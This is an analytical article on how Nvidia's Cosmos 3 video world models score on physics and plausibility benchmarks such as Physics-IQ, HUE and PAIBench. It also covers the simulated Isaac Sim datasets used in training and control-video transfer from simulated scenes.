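The researchers filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They performed each experiment twice and filmed each performance with three fixed cameras, which makes 396 eight-second recordings. *Cosmos 3* calls these 396 scenes, but they show only 66 different experiments. A model receives either the first three seconds of a recording or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a text description, and generates the next five seconds. The description should not reveal what happens.

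Software then marks the pixels that change from frame to frame in the real and generated videos, and compares the marked areas. The basic measure is intersection over union, the area marked in both videos divided by the area marked in either. Suppose a real ball and a generated ball each roll over 100 squares of a table top, and 60 of those squares are the same. Together they cover 140 squares, so the score is 60 / 140, or 43 per cent.

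Physics-IQ calculates this overlap in three ways. Spatial overlap measures where something moved, regardless of when. Spatiotemporal overlap compares the videos frame by frame, so a generated ball that follows the right path but lags by one ball's width scores zero while it rolls. Weighted overlap accounts for how much movement there was at each place, which distinguishes a swinging pendulum from a ball that passes once. A fourth measure, the mean squared error, compares pixel colours.

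Even two real recordings of one experiment do not match perfectly, because dominoes and splashes never behave in exactly the same way twice. Their average spatial overlap is 0.678, and their spatiotemporal overlap is 0.535. Physics-IQ treats this agreement as a score of 100:

$$\text{score} = 100\left[\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{S}{S_r}+\frac{T}{T_r}+\frac{W}{W_r}\right)-(E-E_r)\right]$$

Here *S*, *T* and *W* are the average spatial, spatiotemporal and weighted overlaps, which measure agreement on place, on place and time, and on place and amount. *E* is the pixel error, and the subscript *r* marks the values for pairs of real recordings. In one independent test, Nano's *S*, *T* and *W* were 33.7, 13.5 and 21.4 per cent of the values for real recordings. The average is 22.9, and subtracting 1.2 points for pixel error gives 21.7.

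A video can score low for reasons other than bad physics. If the camera drifts, nearly every pixel changes and the overlap drops sharply, even if the objects move correctly. A video also loses points for showing a possible outcome that differs from the filmed one. The two takes of the real experiment account for this only as much as they differ from each other.

### Nvidia's Physics-IQ scores

*Cosmos 3* reports the following scores.

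| Model | From one image | Best of several | From three seconds of video | Best of several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super | 43.8 | 48.9 | 59.7 | 63.4 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 40.2 | 43.8 | 50.2 | 57.7 |
| Sora 2 | 42.3 | 46.4 | – | – |
| Wan 2.2 A14B | 38.3 | 44.4 | – | – |
| Magi-1 | – | – | 56.0 | 62.6 |

Super scores 59.7 when it receives three seconds of video, almost 16 points more than the 43.8 it scores when it receives one image. A single image doesn't show how fast things are moving, so the model has to infer the motion from the image and a caption, and an error makes the timing wrong in the rest of the video. The 59.7 therefore measures how well Super continues a motion already under way, while the 43.8 also depends on how well it infers that motion.

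The "best of several" columns show the effect of generating several videos from the same input and keeping one. Each video starts from different random noise, so the results vary. If a model gets an experiment right one time in five, eight attempts include at least one success 83 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83. To choose a video without comparing it with the real recording, Nvidia used WMReward, a scoring method built on Meta's V-JEPA 2, a model that predicts a compressed representation of how a video continues instead of its pixels. Roughly, a video scores well if its later frames match what V-JEPA 2 predicts from the earlier ones.

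This selection adds 3.6 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. Wan 2.2 with selection beats Super without it, and selection cuts Super's lead over Magi-1 from 3.7 points to 0.8. A developer making training data overnight has time to generate and discard extra videos, so these scores are realistic for that use. They are less relevant to a robot that has to predict immediately.

### A much lower score in an independent test

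*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark and found problems in more than half of its 198 test videos. Some descriptions were wrong or vague. In one, a tennis ball rolled towards a rubber duck, but it was unclear whether the ball reached it. In other recordings, movement unrelated to the experiment affected the overlap scores. The researchers rewrote the prompts, removed the unrelated movement and changed the formula so that every video counts equally. They then ran six models four times each.

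| Model | Original test and prompts | Original test, improved prompts | Verified test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 29.7 | 32.1 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 27.8 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 25.3 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 23.7 | 25.3 |

All the models started from one image. Nvidia's score for Wan 2.2 was 38.3, only about three points above the independent result with the original prompts, but its score for Nano was 18.5 points above the corresponding result. Chance cannot explain Nano's gap, because its score varied by only about two points from run to run. Nano was slightly ahead of Wan in Nvidia's results but well behind it in the independent test.

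Part of the explanation could be that Rädsch and colleagues gave Nano prompts in ordinary prose, while Nvidia trained it on JSON captions. When they had Claude Opus 4.8 expand the improved prompts, the verified score rose by only about one point. Another difference is that Nvidia's software repeatedly refined its prompts with a method similar to PhyT2V, in which a language model revises a prompt to make the video's physics more accurate.

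A language model that writes a second-by-second caption for a ball rolling toward a duck has to predict what the ball will do. If it writes that the ball hits the duck after one second and the duck slides to the right, the generator only has to draw that. Nvidia's score would then partly measure the language model's knowledge of physics. The score is still a fair measure of the whole system, since developers can also run it with a language model in front, but it doesn't reliably show what the generator learned from video. Nvidia has not published a Physics-IQ score with the plain prompts for comparison.

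The comparison with Sora 2 is also out of date. Rädsch and colleagues measured 42.8 for Sora 2 in October 2025, close to the figure in Nvidia's table, but only 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026 with the same prompts. OpenAI runs Sora 2 as an online service and can change it at any time. Prompts that described a fixed camera more clearly doubled the April score, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement. Much of the low score may therefore have little to do with physics.

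On the verified test, Nano reaches 40.4 per cent of the real agreement on where things move, but only 22.0 per cent when timing also counts.

### Tests of plausibility

In most of Nvidia's other video tests, a person or a model judges whether the video is good and believable, with no real outcome to compare it against. Claude again rewrote the prompts for Cosmos 3 in all of these tests.

PAIBench-G has 1,044 pairs of images and prompts about robots, driving, people, industry, physics and common sense. Half of the score is for visual quality, such as smooth motion and consistent backgrounds, and half is for content, which a vision-language model judges. Nvidia generated five videos for each prompt, both with and without the starting image.

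RBench covers only robots, with 250 cases built around tasks, such as planning a long job or working with others, and 400 built around four types of robot: one-armed, two-armed, humanoid and four-legged. Half of the score measures whether the robot completes the task in a physically sensible way, and the other half measures whether the robot keeps its shape and moves smoothly. Nvidia generated only one video per case.

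Nvidia's own benchmark, Cosmos-HUE, relies on human judgments. Nvidia generated five videos for each of 100 prompts from PAIBench-G. GPT-5.2 wrote simple questions about each prompt, such as whether a cup stays whole until it lands, and human reviewers added questions about faults that GPT-5.2 had missed. Two people answer each question, and a third settles any disagreement. The score is the percentage of "yes" answers, with "unclear" counted as "no".

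Human World Bench is a narrower and harder test, with 180 first-person pictures of people about to do something with their hands, each paired with an instruction. Human raters judge whether the generated video follows the instruction and whether its physics is believable, including the contact between hands and objects. The score is the average of the two pass rates.

| Model | PAIBench-G, from text | RBench | HUE, from text | HUE, from image | Human World Bench |
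|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real video | – | – | 93.6 | 94.4 | – |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 80.0 | 58.1 | 89.3 | 89.6 | 71.9 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 79.4 | 58.4 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 66.9 |
| Veo 3.1 | 79.1 | 56.3 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 67.8 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 76.9 | 58.4 | 90.0 | 87.6 | – |
| Wan 2.6 | 78.6 | 60.7 | – | – | – |
| Wan 2.2 A14B | 78.0 | 50.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 60.7 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 76.5 | 46.0 | 86.5 | 85.6 | 54.7 |
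| Cosmos Predict 2.5, 2B | 76.5 | 46.4 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 32.8 |

Super beats Veo 3.1 at generating video from text on PAIBench-G, but human judges prefer Veo by two points on the HUE prompts, which come from the same benchmark. Seedance also overtakes Super with human judges. When given a starting image, Super and Veo are nearly equal on both tests.

The margin of error for the leading HUE scores is somewhere between Nvidia's figure of about 0.6 points and about six points, so small differences in the table are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Nvidia's figure would make Veo's two-point lead clear, but it treats up to 10,000 answers per model as independent when they concern only 100 prompts. A model that can't render a forklift, for example, will fail many questions about the same prompt. The six-point figure assumes the opposite extreme, in which a model passes or fails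 all the questions about a prompt together.

Another limit is that even real videos lose points. On the HUE questions about physical laws, they score 90.5, while Super scores 85.4 when it starts from text. Real videos can't break the laws of physics, so their missing 9.5 points must come from unclear pictures, badly chosen questions, videos that don't fit their prompts or mistaken judges. Those missing points are almost twice the gap between Super and real videos. HUE can show that Super's videos contain more visible mistakes than real ones, but a score near 90 does not mean that 90 per cent of the physics is right.

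Super's best result against closed models is on Human World Bench, where it leads Veo by 4.1 points. With 180 test cases, a pass rate of about 70 per cent has a margin of error of almost seven points, so this lead could be chance. The 11-point lead over Wan 2.2 is less likely to be. Nvidia's mid-training data included first-person footage of hands at work, which probably helped.

### Why automated scores bunch together

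HunyuanVideo-1.5 and the smaller Cosmos Predict 2.5 have identical PAIBench-G scores for generating video from text. But they differ by almost five points on HUE and almost 22 on Human World Bench, so PAIBench-G doesn't capture most of the difference between them.

The overall scores are close together partly because the quality scores, which make up half of each, barely vary. Across the 11 models that Nvidia tested on generating video from text, quality scores range only from 71.6 to 73.2. One component, smoothness of motion, was between 99.4 and 99.5 for every version of Nano in Nvidia's published ablations, so it can hardly distinguish between good models. Content scores vary by 7.3 points, but averaging them with the nearly constant quality scores shrinks the differences. PBench, an earlier Nvidia benchmark that covers the same six subjects, had the same problem. Nvidia lists eight models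 with PBench quality scores between 69.0 and 70.8.

The vision-language model that judges the videos adds to the problem. It can usually tell whether a video contains a cup and a table, which modern generators nearly always get right, but it is worse at noticing a finger that passes through the cup's handle for three frames. As generators improve, more of their remaining mistakes are brief ones like this, and their scores converge near the top. Nvidia says it created HUE because of this saturation.

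The models' scores for video generated from text span about ten points on HUE, compared with four on PAIBench-G. But HUE still gives partial credit, so a video that passes 18 of 20 questions scores 90 even if one of the two failures is a hand melting into a cup. Human World Bench separates models much more sharply because it passes or fails the whole video. If a generator gets each of 20 details right 90 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, only 12 per cent of its videos are free of mistakes. Raising the accuracy to 95 per cent per detail increases that share to 36 per cent. A developer who plans to train a robot on the videos should probably care more about the share of faultless videos than about the average number of correct details.

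### The leaderboard claims

At launch, Nvidia wrote that Cosmos 3 was "topping the Physics-IQ, R-Bench and PAI-Bench leaderboards". In Nvidia's own results, however, the closed model Wan 2.6 scores higher on RBench, so Cosmos 3 leads only the open models on that benchmark. Nvidia measured the score that put Cosmos 3 first on Physics-IQ, since Google DeepMind, which hosts the benchmark, invites developers to submit their own scores. Nvidia took the top two places on the public PAIBench-G leaderboard, but its researchers could not reproduce the published image-to-video results and used a different judging model for their comparison.

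The Artificial Analysis leaderboards instead use Elo ratings, as in chess, calculated from public votes. On 28 May 2026, a few days before the launch, Super-Image2Video ranked first among open-weight models for animating pictures without sound, and 22nd when closed models were included. It was rated 1,246, and the next open model, LTX-2 Pro, was rated 1,192. On the usual Elo scale, a 54-point lead means winning about 58 per cent of direct comparisons. Super-Image2Video would win about 68 per cent against Wan 2.2 A14B, which was rated 1,111.

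This was a clear lead over other open models at the time, but new models can change the ranking. The votes also measure which video people prefer. Someone comparing two short clips may notice a missing hand but is unlikely to time a falling cup.

Super-Text2Image's first place among open models for still images is even less relevant to physical accuracy, because still images contain no motion. The ranking also reflects the loop that combined Nvidia's model with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The loop stopped early if Gemini scored an image at least nine out of ten and found no severe fault. Nvidia published the instructions for this loop, and developers can use other models in it, including the Cosmos 3 reasoner, but the weights alone probably won't produce the same quality.

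Nvidia also tested Super-Text2Image without the loop on 570 prompts about physical scenes, including robots, building sites and flowing liquids. It satisfied 89.5 per cent of the criteria, compared with 89.6 per cent for the general Super model. The additional image training greatly improved lettering and scores on ordinary prompts, but did not improve the model's score on these physical scenes.

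### Tests with simulated scenes

A simulator can supply a correct outcome for any scene and a record of what caused what. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, built 50 scenes in the 3D program Blender in which one event leads to another, such as a ball hitting a block that then knocks over something else. They gave nine open models each scene's first frame and a description that did not say what would happen. Software compared the movement in the generated videos with the simulation, and a vision-language system answered questions about which events took place.

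| Model | Right place | Right place and time | Right events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 0.252 | 0.043 | 0.357 |
| Wan 2.2 A14B | 0.312 | 0.080 | 0.252 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | 0.204 | 0.055 | 0.196 |
| Average of all nine | 0.194 | 0.043 | 0.193 |

Nano is by far the best at producing the right events, but only average at producing them in the right place at the right time. Its reasoner may help with the events by giving the generator a good representation of a scene in which something is about to fall, but that does not determine how fast the object should fall. The timing measure is extremely strict and, unlike Physics-IQ, does not divide by the agreement between two real recordings, so 0.043 does not mean 4 per cent of perfect physics. Nano's rank is more informative, and it is consistent with the weak timing in the verified Physics-IQ test.

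*One Model, Two Physical Stories* (2026) examines the connection between the reasoner and the generator directly, by comparing Super's written reasoning with its videos. It uses four simple scenes from Isaac Sim: a dropped ball, a cube on a ramp, a cube sliding across a table and a pendulum. Such scenes have answers that anyone can calculate. The sliding cube starts at 1.2 metres a second with a friction coefficient of 0.3, so it should stop after

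$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} = \frac{1.2^2}{2 \times 0.3 \times 9.81} \approx 0.24\ \text{m}$$

or about 24 centimetres, in 0.41 seconds. The researchers checked the released code and confirmed that the generator can draw on the reasoner's tokens through attention. They treat it as an open question where numerical information gets lost along this route.

*Physis-Lang* (2026) describes a version of Nano fine-tuned for physical realism that scores higher than the original on all four physics benchmarks tested. It beats Veo 3.1 on three of them, including Physics-IQ Verified, and trails it by less than a point on the full set of the fourth, VideoPhy-2. These are the developers' own tests of their method, but they suggest that Nano's architecture can learn more than the released weights have.

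### Whether predicting pixels teaches physics

These tests relate to a dispute about whether a model can learn physics by predicting video. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic, argued in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, that a world model should predict an abstract description of the future and leave out unpredictable details. When a cup hits the floor, for example, a model can predict that it will break, but not where every splinter will land. A model that has to generate each splinter uses much of its capacity on details that don't matter for deciding what to do. Cosmos 3 predicts compressed latents instead of raw pixels, but the objection still applies because Nvidia's compressor has to keep enough detail to reconstruct the picture.

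Diffusion models partly avoid this problem because they can generate any arrangement of splinters that fits, rather than having to predict the one true position of each. But generating the splinters still uses model capacity, and a convincing arrangement improves the look of a video without making the fall more accurate.

Another objection, as Motamed and colleagues explain it, is that a model trained only on videos cannot test what happens when it changes something, as a child does with a toy. It may learn that two things occur together without learning which causes the other. The recorded actions in Nvidia's mid-training data partly answer this objection, because they show the model what followed when a robot moved its arm to the left. But the model still cannot choose an action to find out what it causes, and the much larger pre-training stage includes no recorded actions.

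*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, a 2024 study by Bingyi Kang and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence against learning physics from video. The researchers trained video models on simple simulations of moving and colliding balls with known physical laws. The models predicted motion very accurately when speeds and sizes were within the training range. They failed outside it, even on slower balls, which a model that had learned the law of uniform motion would have predicted correctly. Larger models and more data did not fix this. The models seemed to imitate the most similar training example, matching colour before size and speed, instead of applying a general rule.

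Defenders of video prediction reply that a model can't predict frames well without learning something about how objects move. Language models learned grammar by predicting text, and Motamed and colleagues are optimistic that video models could learn much more physics in a similar way. Progress since their paper partly supports them. In January 2025 the best model scored 29.5 on Physics-IQ from several frames of video, and Super now scores 59.7 from three seconds. A model might also be useful in practice without learning general laws if its training data covers nearly every situation a robot will meet. Kang's models did well within the range of their training data, and hundreds of millions of clips cover a very wide range of situations.

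But a generator can score higher for different reasons: it may have learned a general rule, trained on more examples of dominoes, or received a better prompt from a language model. A more revealing test changes one feature of a scene and checks whether only the right consequences change. For example, removing a block from the middle of a chain reaction should leave everything after it still, while everything before it moves as it did originally. Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on 225 pairs of scenes, varying an object's presence, position, size or mass. The nine models generally did poorly, often missing changes that should have occurred or altering things that should have stayed the same.

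This supports the sceptics' description of current video models, but not their prediction that the approach will fail. Testing that prediction would require training two models on the same data with the same amount of computation, one to predict pictures and the other to predict abstract representations. None of these benchmarks makes that comparison. The closest evidence in Nvidia's results is from Physics-IQ, where using V-JEPA 2 to choose among Super's videos raised the score from 43.8 to 48.9. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped to develop, predicts representations. Super could therefore already generate more accurate videos than it usually did, and a model of the kind LeCun favours could identify some of them.

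## How Cosmos 3 works with Omniverse and Isaac simulation

A Cosmos 3 video can show an event correctly but at the wrong speed. Developers who need accurate motion can first calculate it with a physics simulator, then use Cosmos 3 to make the scene look real. Nvidia makes the software for both steps, and also used its simulators to produce training videos for Cosmos 3.

### Omniverse, Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab

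Omniverse is the base layer, with tools for building and rendering 3D scenes. It stores each scene in OpenUSD, an open file format that lists the objects with their shapes, materials and positions. Isaac Sim, which Nvidia (2025) describes as a reference application built on Omniverse, adds robots, sensors and physics. For example, a developer can drive a simulated forklift through a warehouse and record what its camera would see. Nvidia's *Physics Power Unlocked* describes Isaac Lab as an open-source robot learning framework. It can train a policy in many copies of a scene at once.

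Cosmos 3 usually runs after Isaac Sim has exported a video and its labels, such as the position of every box and worker.

### What a physics engine calculates

Isaac Sim leaves the motion to a physics engine. Its established engine is PhysX, and according to Nvidia's *Release Notes*, version 6.0 added experimental support for Newton. An engine stores the position, orientation and velocity of every object and updates them in small time steps. In a common method, one step of length Δt for an object of mass *m* is

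$$v_{n+1} = v_n + \frac{F}{m}\,\Delta t, \qquad x_{n+1} = x_n + v_{n+1}\,\Delta t$$

where *v* is the velocity, *x* the position and *F* the total force. Gravity is easy to include in *F*. Contact is harder, because the engine has to find every pair of touching objects and work out forces that keep them from sinking into each other, with the right friction.

Smaller time steps make the simulated motion more accurate. For a cup that falls 75 centimetres, this method overestimates the distance by about 8.5 per cent at 30 steps a second, and by about 0.5 per cent at 480. Nvidia chose 480 steps a second for its dataset of colliding objects, or 16 for every video frame.

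The motion is therefore an approximation, and it also depends on the friction and mass that someone entered for each object. But the engine records its own scene exactly. If it places a box 4.20 metres from the camera, the label "4.20 metres" is correct for that scene, even if a real box would have slid a little further.

### Why rendered scenes look artificial

A renderer calculates how light travels from light sources to surfaces and into a virtual camera. Modern renderers do this well, but they can only show what someone has put in the scene. A real warehouse floor has tyre marks, dust and torn tape, while a simulated one may repeat the same clean texture. Real cameras also add noise, motion blur, lens flare and compression artefacts. In a guide to making simulated traffic look real, Nvidia says that even a detailed scene has a rendering style that "reveals its simulator origin".

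Repetition is another problem. Nvidia's synthetic driving dataset has 264,000 clips but only eight pedestrian models and three pedestrian animations. A detector trained only on these clips could learn to recognise those eight figures instead of pedestrians in general.

### The five synthetic datasets

Nvidia used five datasets of simulated video in Cosmos 3's mid-training and released them with the model. The datasets cover situations that were rare in the pre-training videos, such as warehouse accidents and robots at work.

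| Dataset | Content | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhyxSim | Objects that fall, roll and collide | 76,489 simulations, each from four cameras | Depth, object outlines, physics values, camera data, captions |
| RobotSim | Robots that walk, handle objects and collide | 208,022 or 386,270 clips | Camera data and captions; others for some clips |
| DriveSim | Unusual traffic situations | 264,000 clips | Captions |
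| SynHuman | People in buildings and city streets | 236,937 clips | Depth, camera data |
| Warehouse | Accidents and routine work | 122,952 clips | Depth, object outlines, boxes, camera data |

*Cosmos 3* gives two sizes for RobotSim, a smaller one in an overview and a larger one in its description of the public release. Nvidia may have trained on the smaller amount, but the paper does not explain the difference.

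PhyxSim has ten types of scene, including dominoes, billiards, a wrecking ball and block towers that collapse when hit. Software varies the number of objects and their sizes, materials and starting speeds. For every object, the dataset records fixed properties such as mass and friction, along with its velocity and rotation in each frame. It also includes the scene files, so anyone with Isaac Sim can replay a collision exactly or change one value and run it again.

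For DriveSim, a language model turned written descriptions into simulated traffic scenes. Software then produced up to ten versions of each scene, varying the time of day, clouds, road surface, vehicles and pedestrians. About a third of the clips show another vehicle cutting in, and 2.7 per cent involve an emergency vehicle. The release contains only video and captions, so developers who want to restyle the clips have to estimate the depth or outlines first.

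At 5,841 hours, SynHuman is by far the longest dataset with a stated running time. It combines 4,050 digital people with 8,184 animations, and the camera follows, circles or flies past them. The Warehouse dataset is only 412 hours long and covers four scenarios: a forklift that narrowly misses a worker, a forklift that hits a shelf, a fire with an evacuation, and a worker picking up a box. RobotSim combines data from several existing generators. Nvidia filtered this data with rules and a vision-language model that checked for visible simulation errors.

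To check that these clips added something new, Nvidia measured how similar each clip was to the nearest of 20,000 groups of pre-training videos. Ordinary pre-training clips had an average similarity of 0.796, while the synthetic datasets ranged from 0.589 for PhyxSim to 0.712 for Warehouse. The researchers conclude that the synthetic data fills gaps in the real data. Some of the lower similarity could equally come from the clips' artificial look, because this measure cannot separate unusual content from unusual rendering.

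### What the datasets added to training

Nvidia tested the datasets by fine-tuning the pre-trained Nano on each one, and on all five together. It then used PAIBench-G to score the videos each version generated from text. The table shows the starting scores and the changes in points.

| Added data | Overall | Driving | Robots | Industry | People | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 79.67 | 70.86 | 87.37 | 88.66 | 85.46 | 94.58 |
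| DriveSim | +0.09 | −0.38 | +0.89 | +0.26 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| RobotSim | −0.01 | −1.03 | +0.23 | −1.22 | −0.47 | −0.08 |
| Warehouse | +0.07 | +0.29 | +0.60 | −0.03 | −0.45 | +0.21 |
| PhyxSim | −0.05 | −1.42 | +0.80 | +0.85 | −0.69 | +0.14 |
| SynHuman | +0.12 | +0.47 | +1.23 | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.02 |
| All five | +0.10 | +0.33 | +0.31 | +0.13 | −0.47 | +0.09 |

Adding all five datasets raised the overall score by only 0.1 points. The changes in individual scores also had little to do with the datasets' subjects. DriveSim lowered the driving score, and RobotSim raised the robot score less than any other dataset. SynHuman, which shows people, raised the robot score the most but lowered the score for people.

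The score for people fell in all six versions. Nvidia's researchers attribute this to simulated humans, who don't yet look or move enough like real people. This is plausible, but all six versions are compared with the same score from the original Nano. If that score happened to be a little too high on those prompts, every version would seem worse. The same caution applies to the score for robots, which rose in all six versions.

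The test also did not include a model trained for the same time on additional real video, so even the small gains may come from extra training of any kind. PAIBench-G is also poorly suited to this test, because it barely separates models that human judges rate very differently. Physics-IQ or a human evaluation might have shown a clearer effect, in either direction. The researchers recommend mixing synthetic sources, and Nvidia combined all five with high-quality real video in mid-training, but the ablation gives no strong reason to expect the synthetic data to help much.

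### From one simulated scene to several videos

In video transfer, a simulated clip serves as the control for a new video instead of as training data for the model.

Nvidia's *Cosmos Synthetic Data Generation* is a tutorial on exporting a scene from Isaac Sim for use with Cosmos. A wheeled robot drives through a warehouse to a point about nine metres away, and CosmosWriter saves five matching videos from the robot's front camera: the rendered colour image, a depth map, a segmentation map that gives each object a flat colour, a shaded version of that map, and an edge map. The videos are 1280 by 720 pixels. One sample script records 120-frame clips, almost the same length as the 121-frame depth example in Nvidia's Cosmos repository.

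Nvidia wrote this tool for the older Cosmos Transfer models, but Cosmos 3 accepts the same main types of control. The control the developer chooses determines how much the model can change.

| Control | What it fixes | What the model can change |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Shape and distance of surfaces | Colours, materials, light, and anything painted on a flat surface |
| Segmentation | Outline of each object | Everything inside the outline |
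| Edges | Outlines and sharp lines, including lettering | Colours, light and smooth surfaces |
| Blurred video | Layout and rough colours | Fine texture and small details |
| Driving map | Lanes, traffic lights, and boxes for vehicles and people | Buildings, weather and the look of every object |

The blurred video is a poor choice for turning a daytime warehouse into a night scene, for example, because it carries the daytime colours. Depth would be better, but it leaves out floor markings. Edges would preserve those markings, but also any unrealistic lines in the simulated textures.

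The control is also less precise than the simulator's own data. According to the *Cosmos 3* model card, the model takes colour video with 8 bits per channel, so a greyscale depth map has 256 levels. If these are spread evenly over 50 metres, each level covers about 20 centimetres, and a thin box lying on a pallet may not show up. PhyxSim stores depth with 65,536 levels, each of which would cover less than a millimetre over the same range.

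Once the depth map is ready, the developer writes several prompts. One might describe a wet floor under weak lamps, another fog at an open loading door, and a third old wooden shelves in bright sunlight. All the generated clips should keep the robot's route and the position of each box. If they do, the labels from the original simulation can be used for all of them, so the developer can get ten labelled clips from ten prompts without rebuilding the scene or rerunning the simulation.

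A driving scene can use a map instead. Software draws the lane lines, road edges and traffic lights as seen from the camera, and represents each car or pedestrian as a box coloured by object type, with shading to distinguish front from back. The model turns this drawing into video of a street. Nvidia's traffic guide starts with a wrong-way driver in the CARLA simulator and uses depth, edges and segmentation as control signals. The generated video has to keep the car on the wrong side of the road because that is what a safety system must learn to detect.

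Scenes with several cameras are more difficult, because the same worker can appear in different jackets in two separately generated videos. Transfer 1, the first of Nvidia's transfer models, had no built-in way to handle several views. In a warehouse recipe for that model, Nvidia uses the same detailed prompt for every camera and gives depth and edges equal weight. This reduces the differences between views but cannot eliminate them.

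### Separate weights for text and control

Cosmos 3 uses separate guidance weights for the prompt and the control video during transfer because the two can conflict. For example, a depth map may show a smooth wall when the prompt asks for rough brick. Following the depth map too closely leaves the wall flat, while following the prompt too closely may move it.

At each denoising step, the network makes three velocity estimates. The first, $v_{tc}$, uses both the prompt and the control video. For $v_t$, the software leaves out the control, and for $v_{nc}$ it keeps the control but replaces the prompt with the description of a bad video. *Cosmos 3* explains the combination in words, and this formula fits the explanation:

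$$\hat{v} = v_{tc} + (w_t - 1)(v_{tc} - v_{nc}) + (w_c - 1)(v_{tc} - v_t)$$

The difference between the first pair of estimates shows the effect of the prompt, and the text weight $w_t$ amplifies it. The second difference shows the effect of the control, which the control weight $w_c$ amplifies. When both weights are 1, only the first estimate remains.

If the three estimates for one number are 0.5 with both the text and the control, 0.4 with the bad description, and 0.3 without the control, Nvidia's recommended weights of 3 for text and 1.5 for control give 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. Raising the control weight to 2 would give 0.9.

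This flexibility takes extra computation. Fifty steps require 150 runs of the generator, and 100 of those runs also process the control video. The researchers report that two weights work better than one, but give no figures.

Transfer 2.5, the last version of the older line, lets users weight each type of control separately. Each type has its own add-on network, called a ControlNet branch. In a driving example, Nvidia sets the weights to 0.4 for depth, 0.5 for segmentation, and 0.1 each for edges and blur. Cosmos 3 has no such branches, because the control video is part of the token sequence. *Cosmos 3* states that the model can combine several types of control, but the model's guidance has only one weight for all of them. If each control enters as its own video, combining them could also exceed the 74,000 tokens on which Nvidia trained. A 121-frame clip at 1280 by 720 with both depth and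 edges would need about 85,600.

### Results on PAIBench-C

PAIBench-C measures how closely a generated video follows its control, such as a depth map. It has 600 real clips, divided equally among robot arms, driving, and everyday activities filmed from a person's viewpoint. Software extracts a control from each clip, and the model generates a new video from that control and a prompt. The software then extracts the same type of control from the generated video and compares the two controls.

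| Model | Visual quality | Segmentation | Blur | Edges | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super | 10.14 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 10.39 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Cosmos Transfer 2.5 | 9.49 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

Both Cosmos 3 models beat Transfer 2.5 on every measure. Super reduces the depth error by about 15 per cent and improves the edge score by 11 per cent. The blur score hardly changes because all three models reproduce the rough layout almost perfectly.

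The segmentation score uses intersection over union, like Physics-IQ, to compare the original and generated object outlines. A score of 0.71 means the outlines are similar but far from identical. The edge score combines the share of generated edges that are correct with the share of original edges that the model reproduced. Edges are so thin that a tiny shift can turn a match into a miss, so a score of 0.50 is better than it may sound. The depth measure ignores errors that stretch or shrink all distances equally, so generating a room twice as deep as it should be would not worsen the score.

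Nvidia concludes that a model does not need a separate branch for each control. The results support this, but they don't show that the new design caused the improvement. The Transfer 2.5 model that Nvidia hosts has 2 billion parameters, while Nano has 16 billion and was trained on much newer data. Nvidia also tuned Cosmos 3's transfer settings on PAIBench-C and trained the model on recordings from AgiBot World, the project that supplied the benchmark's robot clips.

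All 600 clips are real recordings, so the benchmark does not test the conversion of a simulated scene, which usually has simpler geometry.

### Results on AVBench-C

AVBench-C tests transfer from driving maps on 486 single-camera clips. Programs check the car's path, the objects and the general conditions. Trained raters score realism and the accuracy of the road layout on a scale of 1 to 3.

| Measure | Super | Nano | Transfer 2.5 |
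|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in the car's path (lower is better) | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Match of moving objects | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Match of fixed objects | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Weather, time of day and road surface | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Realism, rated by people | 2.86 | 2.82 | 2.59 |
| Lanes and layout, rated by people | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.47 |

The videos look clearly better. The car also follows its intended path more closely, drifting about 30 centimetres over 100 metres instead of 80 centimetres. Nano improves the match of moving objects by 0.05 and Super by 0.02.

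The other three measures barely changed, and two of them matter a lot for labels. Fixed objects such as signs and road edges match no better than before. The researchers write that this score is close to its upper limit but do not explain why the limit would be near 0.41. They also claim that one of the two Cosmos 3 models beats Transfer 2.5 on every measure, but their table shows it slightly ahead on fixed objects and tied on driving conditions.

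Raters gave the road layout a 3 if most lanes and objects were in the right place and a 2 if a few lanes were missing. If they used only these two ratings, Nano's average of 2.50 would mean half of its videos had missing lanes. A developer training a lane detector would have to find and remove those clips. The new models made the street look more real but did not place its lanes more accurately.

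### Nvidia's workflows in 2026

In March 2026, Nvidia presented the Physical AI Data Factory Blueprint, a plan for connecting these steps. Nvidia's *Synthetic Data is having a moment at GTC 2026* (2026) describes it as an open reference architecture for selecting, multiplying and checking data and managing the whole process. That post says the blueprint was announced, while Nvidia's *Into the Omniverse*, published a week after the conference, says it was released. The status of the individual programs matters more to developers.

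| Step | Software | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Build and simulate a scene | Isaac Sim | Released |
| Export the control videos | CosmosWriter | Released, with instructions for Cosmos Transfer |
| Generate realistic versions | Cosmos 3 Nano and Super | Released, with transfer examples |
| Generate them with the older model | Transfer 2.5 | Released, limited maintenance |
| Generate them with the smallest model | Cosmos 3 Edge | Not supported as of August |
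| Select and describe video | Cosmos Curator | Released |
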